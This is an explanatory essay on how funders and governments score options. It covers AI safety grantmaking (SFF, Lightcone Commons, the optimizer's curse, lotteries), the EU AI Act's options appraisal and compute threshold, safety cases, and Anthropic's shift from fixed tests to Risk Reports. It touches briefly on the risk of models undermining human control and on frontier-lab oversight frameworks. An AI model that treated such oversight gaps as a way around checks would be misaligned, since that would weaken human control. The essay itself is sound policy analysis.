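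Suppose a recommender has $300,000 to allocate. The first dollar for project A is worth 10 units, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily to zero at $500,000. For project B, the value starts at 6 and falls steadily to zero at $300,000. The first $200,000 goes to A, whose next dollar is then worth 6, the same as B's first. The projects split the remaining $100,000 equally because the value of further dollars falls at the same rate for both, so A ends up with $250,000 and B with $50,000. A single score for each project could rank A first, but it couldn't show when to start funding B.

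The number here is only a recommender's opinion about the value of the next dollar, though that is the right quantity for a funder to ask about. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains that Tallinn also sets similar curves for how much to defer to each recommender, and can adjust the final amounts. The 2025 round recommended $34.33 million through a main track of six recommenders and two tracks of three each, called Freedom and Fairness. It also included a simulated recommender whose curves were the average of everyone's.

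| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |
| SaferAI | $0 | $307,000 | $4,000 | $0 |

These differences don't directly measure disagreement. Once one track has given the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $1.5 million, another track may have little reason to add more, even if its recommenders also admire the institute. We would need to see the recommenders' curves to find out how far they disagreed.

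The same feature gives recommenders a reason to be dishonest. If they expect others to fund a project, they can understate its value and save money for a personal favourite. Mowshowitz, a recommender in 2025, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the fund is unusually good at keeping participants from gaming the system and excluding those who try. That protection comes from the people involved, so it may be harder to preserve on a larger platform.

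*Lightcone Commons*, a funding platform, launched in 2026 with a plan to distribute $15–25 million in its first round, including most of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money. Evaluators rank projects by where they would send each successive amount of money, and funders can follow one or more evaluators. Funders who want to support the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away overall. If one is willing to fund the project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second pays the rest. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them, which pays for their work but also gives them an incentive to sound confident.

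### Coefficient Giving's written cases

Coefficient Giving uses importance, neglectedness and tractability as headings for a written argument. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes placements in which trainee researchers may write up possible projects under these three factors, including interviews with outside experts. Trainees may also help assess incoming proposals.

In its call for technical safety research, Coefficient Giving marked its favourite topics with a star and those facing a high bar with a dagger. These symbols work like a coarse score. Applicants can use them to see where their chances are best, but the funder assigned them to topics before reading any proposals. The best available grant could still be on a daggered topic, so the high bar needs to allow exceptions.

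Staff also choose where to look for projects. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance closed on January 25, 2026, and the funder decided to devote more staff time to finding important gaps itself. This may uncover projects that nobody would have proposed. But the choice of which gaps to investigate then matters more than any later score, and outsiders are less able to see which ideas staff passed over.

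### The optimizer's curse

A funder that picks the projects with the highest estimated value is likely to be disappointed, even if its estimates are right on average. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains that the option with the highest estimate tends to be one the assessor has overestimated. In the paper's simplest illustration, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. With 100 such options, it would be about 2.5.

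The disappointment is smaller when the options truly differ in quality, because a good option then needs less luck to score highest. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction changed the figures for this part of their simulation but not the pattern. The curse is therefore worst when many proposals are of similar quality, which is also when a funder most wants help from scores.

Their remedy is to combine each score with a prior, which is what the funder would expect of a typical proposal before reading this one. If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves, the calculation is:

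Adjusted score = prior mean + *w* × (score − prior mean)

*w* = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

Suppose the true quality of proposals has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. One proposal scores 9 with a standard error of 2, perhaps because the idea is new and the reviewers had little evidence. Another scores 7 with a standard error of 0.5.

| Raw score | Standard error | Weight on the score (*w*) | Adjusted score |
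|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2 | 5 + 0.2 × 4 = **5.8** |
| 7 | 0.5 | 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 | 5 + 0.8 × 2 = **6.6** |

The proposal that scored 7 should rank higher. If both scores had the same error, correcting for it would shrink them by the same proportion and keep their order, but could still move a proposal below a funding threshold.

The correction depends heavily on the prior. If the standard deviation of proposals' true quality were above about 1.87 instead of 1, the proposal that scored 9 would stay ahead. A funder that thinks a few projects are far better than the rest should therefore shrink high scores less.

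A funder can estimate some of this from its own records. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the spread of true quality from the whole set of options. More simply, if two reviewers score the same proposals independently and their errors are unrelated and equally large, the correlation between their scores equals *w*. If that correlation is 0.2, a single reviewer's 9 in a field averaging 5 should shrink to 5.8. Agreement among NIH reviewers and among AI safety researchers has been low enough to make such heavy shrinkage plausible. If reviewers share a bias, even this correction will be too small.

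### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, took a similar idea further in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally*. An expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Karnofsky argued that it is a mistake for funders to choose only by rough estimates of expected value, with no preference for well-grounded ones. He thought the estimates needed proper adjustments, but that these were usually too hard to put into a formula, so funders shouldn't base their giving entirely on explicit calculations.

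His argument is strongest against huge claims with thin evidence. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error in a claim is as large as the claim itself. A claimed value of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claimed value of 10 to about 0.1, and a claimed value of 1,000 to 0.001, so a more extravagant claim makes the project look worse. This result relies on the bell curve, under which projects worth 1,000 are practically impossible. If a few such projects do exist, the adjustment would mark them down along with the exaggerated claims.

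Karnofsky also contrasted sequence thinking, which follows one chain of estimates to its conclusion, with cluster thinking, which considers several perspectives and limits the influence of any that seem fragile. Suppose project A scores 1,000 times as high as project B in a model, but the applicants' track record, expert opinion and common sense all favour B. A sequence thinker who gives the model a 10% chance of being right and otherwise considers A worthless would still value A at 100 times B. A cluster thinker would treat the model as one of four considerations and probably choose B.

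*The optimizer's curse and how to beat it* (Muehlhauser, 2011) draws a different lesson from the same problem. It recommends keeping the explicit estimates, adjusting them with Bayes' rule and choosing the option with the highest adjusted value. A funder that does this has to state its scepticism as a figure, which others can challenge. Someone using cluster thinking can dismiss an unwelcome estimate as "fragile" without saying how fragile it is.

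Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse wrong-way reductions* (2019) argues that the Bayesian remedy can replace a hard problem with a harder one, because nobody knows the right prior for many philanthropic projects. But it also notes that informal reasoning involves uncertainty, possible bias and something like a search for the best option. A funder who relies on intuition can therefore suffer from the curse too, and has no scores that could help detect it.

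80,000 Hours takes a middle position. It values estimates because people find it hard to grasp that one problem may be hundreds of times larger than another, and because written assumptions are easier to criticise. But its *Research process and principles* also says that the organisation doesn't follow models blindly, and it supports cluster thinking for very uncertain questions.

The disagreement is partly about what a funder knows. A funder with hundreds of similar past grants can estimate a prior and test whether adjusted scores predict results, so Muehlhauser's method is practical. For a first grant of an unfamiliar kind, the prior may be as speculative as the estimate, and Karnofsky's advice to look for independent reasons seems safer. In either case, the funder should record the estimate and any reasons for departing from it.

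### Proposals that divide reviewers

Shrinking uncertain scores can make a funder too conservative, because unusual proposals tend to have uncertain scores. Reviewers may also mark them down for being unusual. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that randomly assigned medical research proposals to evaluators, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave systematically lower scores to highly novel proposals, but the experiment couldn't show whether those proposals would have produced better research.

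Averaging the scores makes this problem worse. On the Long-Term Future Fund's scale, a proposal with scores of 5, 5 and −2 averages 2.67 and misses a threshold of 2.9, while one with three 3s passes. The first could still be the better choice if a few great successes produce most of the value. EA Funds expects this pattern among grants from the Transformative AI Fund, which succeeded the Long-Term Future Fund, and accepts that most of them will achieve little or nothing.

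Funders can back a project when just one reviewer is enthusiastic about it. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, its process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that excite everyone. This helps unusual ideas get funded, but it brings back the optimizer's curse. If 12 reviewers have the same information and make independent errors of about one point, the most enthusiastic will overrate a proposal by about 1.6 points on average. A reviewer's enthusiasm is better evidence when they can name something the others don't know.

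It also matters why the critic gave a −2. The critic may think the project will fail, which would lose only the funder's money, or that it could speed up dangerous AI, which would harm other people. If each reviewer has an independent 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for an excellent one, the chance that at least one will want to fund it is 23% with five reviewers and 64% with 20. Lightcone Commons gives evaluators and funders no way to block one another's grants. The ARM Fund tries to screen out proposals with a high enough chance of doing serious harm, which works like a floor. A funder can combine the two rules by letting one enthusiast approve a project that may fail, but requiring wider agreement if a reviewer gives a specific reason to expect harm.

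### Drawing lots

When the leading proposals are too close to separate, a funder can choose among them at random. In a partial lottery, reviewers reject weak proposals, fund any that clearly stand out and draw lots for the rest.

Choosing by lottery between proposals with close scores can lose little expected quality. Suppose two proposals score 7.2 and 7.0, and both the prior and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. After shrinkage, the gap is 0.1 points, and the higher-scoring proposal has only a 54% chance of being better. Tossing a coin would lose an average of 0.05 points compared with choosing the higher score. If the scores were 9 and 6, the higher-scoring proposal would have a 93% chance of being better, so a lottery would waste useful information.

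The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 to award its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional research. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of applicants. Of the 126 who replied, 63% accepted random selection for these grants and 25% opposed it. For other types of grant, 40% accepted it and 37% opposed it. Supporters hope lotteries will save applicants time, but most respondents said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications. Only 39% of those invited replied, and previous winners were more favourable to the lottery.

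In 2022 the British Academy began a trial that awarded small grants by lottery among applications of sufficient quality, and it has reported a more diverse group of recipients. That could be a reason to use lotteries, but the trial has not shown that they select better research. Funders also can't give applicants a reason for losing the draw.

Random selection lets a funder estimate what its money changed by following both the winners and the losers of a draw, since the two groups differ only by chance at the start. In AI safety, useful results may take years and each round has few near-ties, so a funder would need to pool many draws and decide in advance how to judge the work.

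## Using scores to compare policies for governing AI

A government choosing how to regulate AI usually passes one law and never sees what the alternatives would have done. Unlike a research funder, which can make hundreds of grants and learn from the results, it has to do most of its checking beforehand, in an options appraisal.

### From objectives to a recommendation

The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), which covers regulation as well as spending, divides an appraisal into four steps:

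1. Officials explain why the government should act and set objectives that are specific, measurable and time-limited.
2. They draw up a longlist of ways to meet the objectives and discard those that would fail or that nobody could deliver.
3. They study a shortlist of about five options in detail. One is always "business as usual", which means what would happen without the proposal.
4. They recommend one option to the people who will decide.

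Suppose a department wants outside experts to test the most capable AI models before release. The Green Book suggests considering the policy's scope, the type of solution, who delivers it, how to introduce it and how to pay for it. Three choices under each heading would give 243 combinations (3⁵), so a workshop rates each choice separately as green, amber or red and records a reason for each rating. A red choice drops out whatever its other merits, as an option that scores below a floor would.

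The workshop's participants pick a favourite scope before they consider solutions, so a mistake about scope affects everything that follows. If they decide to cover only models on sale to the public, they may never discuss how to test a model that a company uses internally.

### When British guidance allows scoring

The Green Book allows multi-criteria decision analysis, with swing weights and an expert facilitator, for narrowing the longlist. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* reserves it for cases where no option clearly leads on the colour ratings and the technical trade-offs are complex. If the group can't agree on a score or weight, the facilitator should record the disagreement and test later whether it changes the result.

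The Green Book objects to simple weighting and scoring because it "lacks an objective basis". Swing weights are opinions too, but they refer to a stated improvement, which other people can dispute.

Officials have to analyse the shortlist with cost-benefit analysis, which values both costs and benefits in pounds, or cost-effectiveness analysis, which values only costs in pounds. A weighted total can't replace them because it doesn't show whether any option is worth having. Suppose policy A costs £90 million and has benefits worth £60 million, while policy B costs £80 million and has benefits worth £20 million. The benefits differ by £40 million and the costs by £10 million, so the correct swing weights are 0.8 for benefits and 0.2 for costs. A then beats B by 80 points to 20, although A would leave the country £30 million worse off.

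The Department for Communities and Local Government similarly accepted scoring in its older manual as a complement to cost-benefit analysis, but not as a substitute for it where people can value the effects in money.

Many of the most important effects of AI policies are hard to value. A switching value, the level at which a key assumption would change the verdict, can help. If a testing regime costs £500 million and a major accident would cost £100 billion, the regime breaks even when it cuts the chance of the accident by 0.5 percentage points. Experts may not know the true reduction, but they can discuss whether it is likely to be larger or smaller than that.

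A ratio of benefits to costs in pounds can mislead as easily as a score. In *Green Book Review 2025 one year on*, HM Treasury rejects arbitrary thresholds for this ratio and says it doesn't allocate money simply by using the ratio to rank projects with different objectives.

### Five options for the AI Act

The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, began with an appraisal of this kind. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) compared five options with a baseline of no new law specific to AI:

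- Option 1 was a voluntary label for trustworthy AI.
- Option 2 was a set of separate rules for particular sectors or problems.
- Option 3 was a single law with mandatory requirements for high-risk uses.
- Option 3+ added voluntary codes of conduct for other uses.
- Option 4 applied the mandatory requirements to all AI, whatever the risk.

The Commission compared the options on four criteria. Effectiveness covered four objectives: safety and fundamental rights, legal certainty, enforcement, and a single European market. Efficiency was the ratio of costs to benefits, coherence was how well an option fit with other EU policies, and proportionality was whether it went further than necessary.

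The Commission summarised the comparison in a table of symbols, from 0 ("same as baseline") to +++ ("much better than baseline"). It told readers to read the marks only vertically, presumably so that they would compare options on one criterion at a time and not add up each option's marks. The marks below follow the written verdicts on effectiveness, but the totals are not the Commission's.

| Option | Safety and rights | Legal certainty | Enforcement | Single market | Total |
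|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary label | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | 1 |
| 2. Separate rules | + | + | + | + | 4 |
| 3. High-risk uses | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ | 8 |
| 3+. High-risk uses and codes | ++ | ++ | ++ | +++ | 9 |
| 4. All AI | +++ | ++ | +++ | ++ | **10** |

The Commission recommended option 3+, even though option 4 has the higher total here. It judged that option 3+ was cost-effective and proportionate, and that option 4 was neither.

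### Would different weights change the result?

Adding the marks goes against the Commission's instruction, but it shows what the recommendation depends on. Number the weights of the four objectives *w*₁ to *w*₄ in the order of the columns. Option 4 is one mark ahead on safety and on enforcement, and one behind on the single market:

Lead of option 4 over option 3+ = *w*₁ + *w*₃ − *w*₄

If the other three objectives share the remaining weight equally, option 3+ overtakes option 4 only when the single market objective has more than 40% of the weight. Equal weights would give that objective 25%, so a modest change from equal weights wouldn't alter the order.

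Now include the verdicts on cost. Suppose a pass on efficiency or proportionality counts as 1 and a fail as 0, and effectiveness is a share of the maximum 12 marks. Option 4 leads by 1/12 on effectiveness, and coherence makes no difference because both options did equally well on it. Let *q* be the combined weight of efficiency and proportionality, with 1 − *q* left for effectiveness. Option 3+ wins if:

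*q* > (1 − *q*) ÷ 12

This means that *q* has to be above about 8%. The Commission's choice therefore survives almost any weights that take cost seriously.

The comparison counts cost more than once. Option 4 failed on efficiency and proportionality largely because of its total cost to businesses, and the Commission also marked it down on the single market because higher costs could mean fewer products. If we drop proportionality and give option 4 the third plus for the single market, option 3+ wins as long as efficiency has a weight of at least about 14%. The repeated counting makes option 4 look worse than it should, but even with that corrected, option 4 would win only if cost had very little weight.

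No set of weights can put option 3 ahead of option 3+, because option 3+ scores at least as well on every criterion. Option 3+'s one extra plus depends on how many companies adopt the voluntary codes, which the Commission admitted was uncertain.

### Criticism from inside the Commission

The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews impact assessments before publication, gave the first draft a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020. According to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), the draft described the legal form of each option but not its precise content, and the set of options was incomplete. The Board wanted alternatives for the list of banned practices, the definition of high-risk systems and the obligations. It also couldn't tell whether the fixed costs would keep small companies out of the market.

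This criticism concerns choices that no change in weighting could fix. Someone may agree that a law should focus on high-risk uses but think the Commission chose the wrong ones, and comparing five broad legal forms can't settle that disagreement.

The Board approved a revised version in 2021 but said it still didn't justify the cost figures or give their sources. In the draft, complying with the requirements would initially cost a business €6,000–7,000 per application, and verifying compliance another €3,000–7,500. The benefit of fewer risks to safety and rights was "not quantifiable".

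The doubts about cost matter less for comparing option 3+ with option 4 than for deciding whether to legislate at all. Option 4 cost the same per application as option 3+ and covered far more applications, so it was bound to cost more in total. But without reliable costs or any estimate of the main benefit, nobody could calculate whether option 3+ was better than doing nothing, so the Commission had to argue in words that it was.

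### The option nobody scored

None of the five options had a category for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and serve as the basis for other companies' products. Under option 3+, a provider would certify a high-risk system for a specific intended purpose. That works for software that sorts job applications, but it is hard to apply to a model that also writes code and answers medical questions, especially when its developer doesn't know what customers will build with it.

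ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the EU was still negotiating the law. The final act has a chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties for providers of models that pose a "systemic risk". Option 3+ relied on national authorities for enforcement, with a European board to coordinate them, but the final act lets the Commission's AI Office supervise the providers of general-purpose models directly.

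The original comparison may have been useful for the part of the law it covered. But it isn't evidence for the finished act, because officials didn't compare the rules on general-purpose models with alternatives in that assessment. A government that adds a major component during negotiations should appraise the new package before the final vote.

### The line at 10²⁵ operations

Under the new chapter, a model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations such as additions). The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a lower figure, 10²³, as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose.

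A common rule of thumb for language models is:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, just under the 10²⁵ threshold. With 120 billion parameters, it would take 1.08 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. Nobody thinks danger suddenly appears between those sizes, but the provider of the larger model has to test it for misuse, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

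The law allows exceptions to the numeric threshold in both directions. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. When it does, it can argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the model keeps its classification.

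Guidelines from July 2025 put the burden of proof on the provider. *EU Commission* (Orrick, 2025) explains that the Commission will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold and anything else that affects its capabilities. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes a related precaution. When a developer makes a smaller model from a larger one, the computing power used for the original also counts towards whether the smaller one is a general-purpose model. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the rules by counting only the last stage, which uses the least computing power.

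For a model below the line, the Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It has to consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the act:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computing power used for training;
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on tests of capability, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use;
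- its reach in the European market, with a high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end users.

Annex XIII has no weights, total or pass mark, so it works as a checklist for a written judgement. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation once six months have passed.

### How well the threshold works

Computing power is a useful first test because a developer can calculate it before training ends and an inspector can check it afterwards. The EU's presumption is also more cautious about uncertainty than Anthropic was in August, when the company reported "not yet" about a doubling it couldn't rule out. A provider above the EU's computing threshold has to take the precautions unless it can show that its model is safe enough.

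For models below the threshold, the Commission has to first notice the model and then make the case. This protection depends on having enough capable staff. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement was about to begin.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes less accurate over time. Suppose training methods become three times as efficient every year. A capability that takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations today would take 10²⁵ next year and about 3.3 × 10²⁴ the year after, so a new model could have that capability and fall well below the threshold. Developers are also spending more on computing power, which puts a growing number of ordinary models above it.

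Correcting these errors would mean moving the threshold in opposite directions. Euronews (2025) reported in November that the CCIA, a technology lobby group, wanted the EU to raise the "outdated compute threshold". A higher threshold would spare more ordinary models but also miss more of the efficient ones. This is a good reason to keep both routes for judgement even if the threshold changes.

Another difficulty is that the law defines high-impact capabilities relative to other models. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* quotes the definition as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced models. This standard rises with every new generation, but a model that can help someone make a pathogen doesn't become safer when a rival releases a more capable one. The Commission should consider what a model can do as well as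 how it compares with its competitors.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, left the 10²⁵ figure unchanged. The Commission can update the figure without a new law, and the AI Act requires it to do so when technical progress makes it necessary. Article 52, which sets out the classification procedure, requires a public list of models with systemic risk. It doesn't require the Commission to publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting a provider's arguments, although outsiders would need those reasons to check whether the Commission treats similar models alike.

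### Scoring a policy as if it will work on paper

Policy comparisons often score laws on what they would do if fully enforced. When the European Commission assessed option 3, it assumed that national authorities would have "adequate financial and technical resources". The draft had allowed for between one and 25 full-time staff in each member state and five at EU level.

Progress since then has been uneven. A European Parliament briefing, cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their single contact points for market surveillance, which were due in August 2025. Option 3+ got most of its marks from the requirements for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reports that the Omnibus postponed these requirements from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and until August 2028 for AI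 inside regulated products such as medical devices and toys.

The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and the office sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Applying the same discount for poor enforcement to every part of the law would therefore be wrong.

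Assessors can estimate how much a policy would achieve if fully enforced and what share of it governments will enforce, then multiply the two. Suppose licensing every AI developer would cut a risk by 50%, but regulators could enforce only 30% of the requirement. If the benefit is proportional to enforcement, licensing would cut the risk by 15%. A narrower rule that would cut the risk by 30% if fully enforced, and that regulators could enforce at 80%, would cut it by 24%. Adding a separate score for feasibility would have the same fault as adding one for tractability.

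The Green Book takes a compatible approach. It makes achievability a condition for reaching the shortlist, and tells officials to correct for optimism by raising their estimates of cost and time and lowering their estimates of benefits.

Assuming realistic enforcement also changes how the EU's options compare. Option 4 scored highest on safety and enforcement because it covered all AI, but it would have put much more strain on the authorities. If it earned two pluses on each instead of three, its total would fall from 10 to 8, behind option 3+ with 9. Those two judgements about enforcement affect the totals more than a modest change in the weights would.

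### Scoring a policy as if other countries stand still

The effect of a national policy can also depend on what other governments do. The Commission warned that a voluntary label might leave member states dissatisfied and lead them to pass incompatible laws. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board asked it to also assess the risk that companies would develop some high-risk applications outside Europe.

The problem is larger for an international body or a pause in development, neither of which was among the Commission's five options. Suppose a government scores three policies from 0 to 10 for how much they reduce the danger from advanced AI, with each point standing for the same reduction. The numbers are invented.

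| Policy | Other leading countries cooperate | Other leading countries carry on |
|---|---|---|
| National safety rules | 6 | **5** |
| International inspections | 8 | 4 |
| Pause in development | **9** | 1 |

A single score for the pause would hide the fact that it could be either the best or the worst policy. If *p* is the chance that the others cooperate, the expected scores are:

National rules: 5 + *p*

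International inspections: 4 + 4*p*

Pause: 1 + 8*p*

National rules are best if *p* is below one-third, inspections if it is between one-third and three-quarters, and a pause if it is higher. Two officials could agree on every number in the table and still recommend different policies because one is more optimistic about diplomacy. They should argue about *p*, which a rubric with one column would leave out.

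The chance of cooperation may also depend on the policy. Other countries might be more willing to accept inspections than a pause, so each policy may need its own estimate of *p*. If *p* is 0.6 for inspections and 0.2 for a pause, their expected scores are 6.4 and 2.6.

Policies can depend on one another too. A pause may need inspections to show that everyone is keeping to it, in which case the government should score the two as a package.

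### Comparing policies across scenarios

When nobody can agree on the probabilities, a government can compare policies across scenarios. Officials describe a few plausible futures that differ in things the government doesn't control, such as whether rivals cooperate or AI progress speeds up. They then work out what each policy would do in each future and look for a policy that performs acceptably in all of them.

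Officials can compare the policies by regret, the gap between a policy's result and the best result available in the same scenario. In the table above, the maximum regret is 3 points for national rules, 1 for inspections and 4 for a pause. Inspections have the lowest maximum regret, and officials can work this out without estimating *p*.

This calculation still needs scores whose differences are meaningful, and adding another policy can change the order of the existing ones, a problem known as rank reversal. The choice of scenarios can also decide the result. For example, the pause ranks first if officials leave out the future in which rivals carry on. Describing the outcomes in words and real units, including who would bear the harm, is often more informative than reducing each scenario to a number.

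Scenarios can also help officials plan for a change of policy. A government might start with national rules while negotiating inspections, and state what evidence of cooperation would justify a pause. A table with one fixed policy per row would leave out this option.

In 2021, a scenario might have exposed the gap in the Commission's list. GPT-3, a language model that could do many different tasks, had come out the year before. Officials could have imagined a future in which thousands of products relied on a few such models, and asked who, under each option, would be responsible for a fault in one of those models. They would then have had a reason to consider rules for the models themselves before they scored the options.

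## Replacing a score with a written argument

Officials who describe outcomes in words gain detail, but they can lose a rubric's main advantage, which is that everyone has to answer the same questions. Confident prose can also hide gaps in an assessment, just as a total score can. A serious qualitative review guards against this by stating a claim, the evidence for it, the reasoning that connects them, the strongest objections, and what would change the conclusion.

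For verified access, one of the three safeguards against biological misuse, the developer might write the following (the findings are invented):

1. Claim: over the next year, people without specialist training won't get useful help with a pathogen from our public service.
2. Evidence: a skilled test team took seven weeks to get dangerous instructions. Our identity checks stopped 397 of the 400 applications that testers made with false credentials.
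3. Reasoning: untrained attackers are less skilled than the test team, and most will give up long before seven weeks.
4. Objections: an attacker could buy an account from someone who has already passed the checks. The checks also wouldn't restrict a thief who stole the model.
5. What would change our minds: verified accounts on sale for under $1,000, or a test team that succeeds within a week.

The rubric reduced all of this to a 4 for resistance to circumvention. With a written argument, a critic can dispute a particular step instead of only proposing another number. The reasoning is the weakest step here, because the time a test team needs is a poor guide to what an attacker with a bought account could do. The developer should write the fifth part before the test results arrive, for the same reason that it should set the weights before anyone sees the totals.

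### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. Its writers split the main claim into smaller claims, and split those again until each one rests on something a reader can check, such as a test result or an inspection.

The method comes from industries where one accident can kill many people. In 1988, explosions and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. After a public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen, Britain required offshore operators to submit safety cases to a regulator. British nuclear operators have to write them too. In both industries, the operator has to show that the installation is safe enough to run.

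A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

AI developers face the same temptation and have much less science to rely on. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. She would rather outside investigators produce new evidence, and publish as much of it as possible, than check whether a company's safety case holds together.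 Publication would also let other scientists judge the investigators' work.

### From safety levels to strong arguments

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, each with a list of required protections. The company promised to pause if it couldn't put the protections in place before its models reached the next level.

Anthropic moved away from fixed tests in stages. In October 2024, it stopped naming the deciding tests in advance and instead required its staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. In February 2026, it conceded that confidently ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It replaced the whole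 policy two weeks later.

For more capable models, Anthropic now asks for a "strong argument" instead of a list of controls. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon, its developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the model. The original four criteria in the safeguards example left out theft. Anthropic made this change because it can't yet specify which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold, or which protections will then be enough.

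That reason is good, since Opus 4.6 had scored too high on most of the automated research tests for them to rule anything out. But the February rewrite also turned many of Anthropic's own promises into recommendations for the whole industry, which the company won't commit to following alone in case less careful rivals overtake it. The difficulty of choosing tests doesn't justify that change. A company can promise to hold back a model until it has a strong argument without saying which tests it will use. Anthropic does promise this for models past its automated research threshold, but only while it has a clear lead over its competitors.

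### What goes into a Risk Report

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Each report has to include:

- the catastrophes the company considered and how each could happen;
- test results and other evidence about what the models can do and how they behave;
- the protections in place and how well they work;
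- the risk that remains, for each danger and overall;
- whether the models have crossed any thresholds;
- why the benefits justify the risk;
- notable departures from the practices described in the previous report.

A report of this kind can reveal problems that a checklist would miss. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August 2026 report disclosed that Anthropic's bioweapon filters had not covered these contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic would have earned a point throughout those eleven months under a rubric that gave one for having filters.

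Anthropic's own experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it and decide what to do about the models. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Both bodies must also give their approval if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' AI.

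Outside review is required when the Trust asks for it, or when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version can't judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated research. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons.

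It is already unclear when the first of these rules applies. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic said it had met the research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold. If the company has met the threshold but none of its models has, Anthropic could argue that it has no "highly capable" model and that the rule doesn't apply.

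So far, Anthropic has sought more review than its policy requires. METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports, and the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's.

### Where tests end in three frameworks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind give preset test results a larger role. The table describes OpenAI's 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, which the company revised in April 2026.

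| Developer | What tests do | Who decides | Standard for going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
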